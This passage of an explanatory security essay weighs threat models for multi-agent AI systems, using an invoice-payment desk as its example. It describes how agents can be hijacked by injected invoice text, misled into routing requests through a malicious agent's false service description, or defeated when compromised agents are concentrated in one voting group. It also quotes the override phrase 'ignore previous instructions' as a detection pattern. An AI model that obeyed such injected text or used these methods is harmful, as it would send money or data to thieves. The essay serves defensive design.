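Voting needs several agents that can do the same job independently. When Wang and colleagues reduced each group to one agent and made one of those agents hostile, ReMA succeeded every time. Many systems have at least one job that only one agent does. The invoice desk has one Planner and one Payer. SecMAS itself has one manager, which divides up the task and writes the final answer, so a hostile manager can ignore the vote.

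Adding more Payers could make the desk less safe. If any of ten Payers can send money alone, an attacker needs to control only one of them. As with approvals, a vote among the Payers protects the money only if the payment tool itself enforces the result.

Voting also can't correct a false source. If a thief forges an invoice with a different account number, ten honest Readers will all report that number accurately. The vote will be unanimous but wrong, even though every assumption about the number of hostile agents is true, because voting also assumes that honest responses are close to the correct answer. Adding more Readers can't fix this, but checking the account number against a supplier list from another source might reveal the forgery.

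The limit on hostile agents also applies to each group separately. The SecMAS experiments used four groups of ten agents, so five hostile agents would be an eighth of the system. If all five were in the same group, they would make up half of it, and the theorem would no longer apply. An attacker who can choose which agents to take over will therefore concentrate on one group.

Finally, the protection is expensive. SecMAS used ten agents for each role, but when there was no attack, its answers were no better than those from other ways of combining the same responses. A company would pay for up to ten times as many model calls mainly to protect against attacks, and would still need another way to protect the agent that sends the money.

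## When is the weaker threat model good enough?

A defense that needs ten times as many model calls is worth paying for only if the company might face the attacker it guards against. Anyone can email a document to the invoice desk, but few people can rewrite its agents' instructions. For many decisions the indirect threat model is the better choice, provided that another safeguard limits the damage if an attacker gains control of an agent.

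### What the indirect model does well

The indirect model matches the access most outsiders have. Someone who can rewrite the Planner's instructions probably has an administrator's login, and may also be able to change the Payer or copy the company's records. An attacker who can rewrite one agent and do nothing else may be rarer than either an outsider who can only influence agents or an intruder with broad access.

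The weaker threat model also lets a company measure its risk by sending test invoices to the desk it already runs. If none of 1,000 works, the company can be 95% confident that similar invoices succeed less than 0.3% of the time. There is no similar test for how often attackers take over the Planner, because that depends on passwords, suppliers and cloud settings. The company must repeat the invoice test as attacks change. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

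A buyer comparing two single-agent products learns little by assuming that the attacker controls the agent, because both products fail under that assumption. The buyer can rank them by how often attacks with injected text succeed, but the test has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between attack success rates of 1% and 2%, the buyer needs about 2,300 injected texts for each product.

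Measured rates also help a company decide what to spend. If it receives 50 hostile invoices a year, each succeeds with probability 0.5%, and a success costs €4,000, the expected loss is

50 × 0.005 × €4,000 = €1,000 a year

Spending €20,000 a year on an extra approving agent would be a waste against this threat. Assuming a stronger attacker can also make the system less useful. MaMa's personal assistant, for example, became nearly useless once it had to withstand three hostile agents.

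However, this calculation leaves out rare disasters. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that someone takes over the Payer and empties an account holding €2 million. The expected loss is €10,000 a year, ten times the loss from hostile invoices. The 1 in 200 is a guess, and injection tests can't make it more accurate. If the bank stops payments at €20,000 until a person has reviewed them, the expected loss falls to €100 a year.

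### Which attacks have people seen?

The largest independent search for injected text covered 1.2 billion web addresses. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of them, and only 2% were in comments and other posts by users. Many were meant to keep AI systems away from a site's content, identify bots or improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers.

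Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models by having them summarise pages containing such text. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

In April 2026, Google reported finding pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to deter AI agents, along with a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as they get cheaper. Google sells AI agents, so it has an interest in the subject, but its findings agree with those of the independent study.

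Both searches relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A careful thief would avoid those phrases and would email one company rather than publish a web page. The searches are therefore good evidence that crude attacks are common, but weak evidence about expert ones. They also don't measure how often attackers take over agents, since a stolen login leaves no trace on a public web page.

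An older debate concerned how sophisticated real attackers are. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers concentrate on elaborate attacks while real attackers use simple ones. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most affect a model's output, and they found no incident involving gradients in a public database of AI incidents. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a company's detector could not confidently classify. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

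The money and effort an attack takes explain much of this. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. But when Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking machine learning, they found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort. They conclude that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are worth having because such attackers are more common.

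They concede that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. A database of incidents omits attacks that nobody noticed. Simple tools can also be powerful. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones. ReMA, the attack that defeated most ways of combining agents' answers, also works by trial and error.

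### How federated learning overestimated its attackers

Researchers in federated learning, the field that SecMAS's selection rule comes from, had the same argument about threat models several years earlier. In their systems, each device computes an update from its own data, and a server combines the updates into a shared model.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, observed that earlier studies typically assumed attackers controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, had about a billion installations, so 25% would have been 250 million phones. Somebody who could control that many, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably also take over the server, which the usual threat models assume is honest.

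They proposed limits for two attackers who closely resemble the ones in the agent debate. A data poisoner changes the training examples on a device but not its software, and might reach 0.1% of devices. A model poisoner breaks into the device and can send any update to the server. This is harder, so 0.01% of devices is more realistic. The table shows the shared model's accuracy when the server simply averages the updates.

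| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Model poisoning did more damage than data poisoning on every dataset, even with a tenth as many compromised devices, so control gave the attacker a large advantage even when the number of compromised devices was realistic. But low-overhead defences were enough. When the server combined updates in ways designed to resist attacks, compromising up to 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings.

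*Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) still assumed that 20% of participants were malicious and described this as practical. By contrast, *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found that data poisoning had a negligible effect when it involved up to 5% of participants.

Other replies questioned whether a large share is really so expensive. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, point out that an attacker can mix a few compromised devices with many fake ones. They assumed that any hacked device costs $1 but only one in a hundred runs the target app. In one test, malicious participants made up 20% of the total and the server used the median of the updates:

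| Malicious participants | Cost | Accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so a $250 attack did nearly as much damage as a $20,000 one. This is consistent with the earlier argument, because Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that large services keep out fake accounts, but it shows that the right attacker budget to assume depends on who can join. An attacker may be able to afford a majority of the agents on an open marketplace where anybody can register one, but a stranger can't add an agent to a private invoice desk.

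Coordination may not be a serious obstacle either. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested compromised devices that never communicate, as if the same malware had infected them all. The attack still got past most defences, though the default setup made 20% of participants malicious. Agents hijacked by a single document likewise share the attacker's instructions without having to communicate.

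Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied only attacks that make a model worse in general. A benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, includes an attack that typically uses one participant to make the model misclassify inputs containing a chosen trigger. An invoice thief similarly needs only one false payment, so the desk can lose the money even if it does most of its work correctly.

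The percentages from federated learning mean little for a system of three agents. The useful lesson is to justify the budget by asking how the attacker would gain control of each agent and what that would require.

### Attackers between the two extremes

Some attackers legitimately run one agent in somebody else's system. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with one properly registered agent and ordinary privileges. The agent can publish false descriptions of itself and return false results, but it can't steal logins, rewrite other agents or collude. A supplier who provides the invoice desk with a translation agent would be in this position.

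They built 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The tasks in each pair differ only in one thing the attacker's agent does. In a finance example, a coordinator needs to know whether a batch of payments has been approved, and the attacker changes the description of its own service so that the coordinator asks that service instead of the proper source. This counts as a local success, but it causes harm only if the payments agent then believes the service's false answer and acts on it.

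The agents communicated through three existing protocols (A2A, ANP and BCS) and ran on MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.6 Terra. Local success rates were often 90% or more, but the share of local successes that led to harm ranged from 7% to 100%. With GPT-5.6 Terra on ANP, for example:

| Attack | Local success | Local successes that led to harm | Attempts that led to harm, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
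| False content in a message or result | 89% | 13% | 11% |
| Work sent to the wrong agent or audience | 57% | 93% | 53% |

Agents often checked false content before relying on it but rarely corrected a wrong route, so a designer who looked only at local success would protect the wrong part of this system.

Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether a message has the authority for its proposed use. On finance tasks, it lowered local success from 86% to 54%, and the share of those successes that led to harm from 66% to 31%. By these figures, harm fell from roughly 56% of attempts to 17%. The share of task pairs that ran to completion fell from 99.8% to 95.1%.

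The rates are high partly because the researchers chose tasks in which the attacker's contribution mattered to the outcome. The agents and the judge also ran on the same model, so they may make the same mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can do a lot of harm with one agent and no special access.

Cryptographers have another intermediate model, the covert adversary, which Aumann and Lindell introduced in 2007. A covert adversary is willing to cheat, but not if it is likely to get caught. Suppose that cheating gains G if it succeeds, getting caught costs L, and the chance of getting caught is d. Cheating then pays only if

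d < G / (G + L)

If a translation supplier could steal €4,200 but would lose a contract worth €50,000, the company needs about an 8% chance of catching it to deter it. Checking one invoice in ten at random should be enough. If the supplier could steal €500,000, the chance would have to be about 91%. Deterrence doesn't work on an anonymous thief, who has no contract to lose, and the risk of getting caught may not deter a hijacked agent. The covert model therefore suits known suppliers and employees who might cheat in small ways over a long period.

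### What official guidance assumes

In *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), the US standards agency NIST advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside their network, not to treat location as a reason to trust a user or device, and to check each access request separately. This is close to the controlling model, but it doesn't specify a budget, and it depends on the organisation keeping control of the software that makes access decisions.

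OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, covers both kinds of attacker in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). The first risk is that an attacker hijacks an agent's goal, for instance with injected text. Others include compromised suppliers, insecure messages between agents, and rogue agents.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers attackers who influence an agent without controlling it. It warns that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection and advises them to limit what a successful attack can do. This advice leads to much the same designs as zero trust, because narrow permissions limit the damage whether an attacker has fooled an agent or taken it over.

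Schroeder de Witt and colleagues go further. They want designers to plan for threats that systems of agents make possible but few people have yet observed, and to do so while architectures and protocols are still changing. Their argument is strongest for a protocol that thousands of companies will use for years, because mistakes in it will be hard to undo. A company that tries out an invoice desk for a month can change it much more easily.

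### Choosing an attacker for the invoice desk

Suppose the company adds a Translator from an outside supplier, and can tolerate a loss of €20,000. It begins by listing who supplies each agent, what the agent reads and what it can do without help:

| Agent | Supplier | What it reads | What it can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Outside firm | Foreign invoices | Falsify a translation |
| Reader | The company | Invoices and translations | Report a false account number |
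| Planner | The company | Employees' requests and the Reader's reports | Approve a false payment |
| Payer | The company | The Planner's approvals | Send money |

It then takes four more steps:

1. **List what could turn agents hostile, and how many each cause could affect.** A dishonest supplier controls the Translator. A hostile invoice might hijack the Translator, the Reader and, if the text survives in the Reader's report, the Planner. One agent's stolen login gives access to one agent if permissions are narrow, but perhaps to all four if they are broad.
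2. **Choose the attacker and the budget.** The budget should be at least the size of the largest group that one plausible cause can affect. With narrow permissions, that is three here, because of the invoice. Injection tests might justify a lower number if the text never gets past the Reader, but a few clean results wouldn't be enough.
3. **Work out the largest loss if that group is hostile.** The Translator, Reader and Planner can together send the Payer a false but consistent request, so the company could lose the whole €2 million in the account.
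4. **Compare that with the tolerable loss.** If it is too high, the company has to reduce the group, for example by keeping raw invoice text away from the Planner, or limit what the group can do.

The cheapest solution is probably to have the bank limit payments. Suppose the bank pays only accounts on a list that a person maintains, and at most €4,000 per working day. If an employee checks the statement every week, the loss can't exceed 5 × €4,000, or €20,000. The company can then reasonably use the indirect model for its remaining decisions about theft, such as which language model to buy and which filter to install.

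A company can also make the opposite mistake, by assuming a controlling attacker and then rearranging agents that can't stop it. If a thief controls the Payer, and the Payer can send money without anybody else's permission, adding an Approver, a second Planner and three guardians makes no difference unless one of them can actually block the payment. The most the company can lose is

the smaller of the balance and (daily limit × days until someone notices)

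None of the terms depends on how the other agents are arranged. The company can lose €2 million to one hostile agent without a limit, but at most €20,000 with the limit, even if all four agents are hostile. The exact budget therefore no longer matters for theft. The limit doesn't stop a hostile Reader from leaking the supplier list, so the company has to repeat the steps for that harm.
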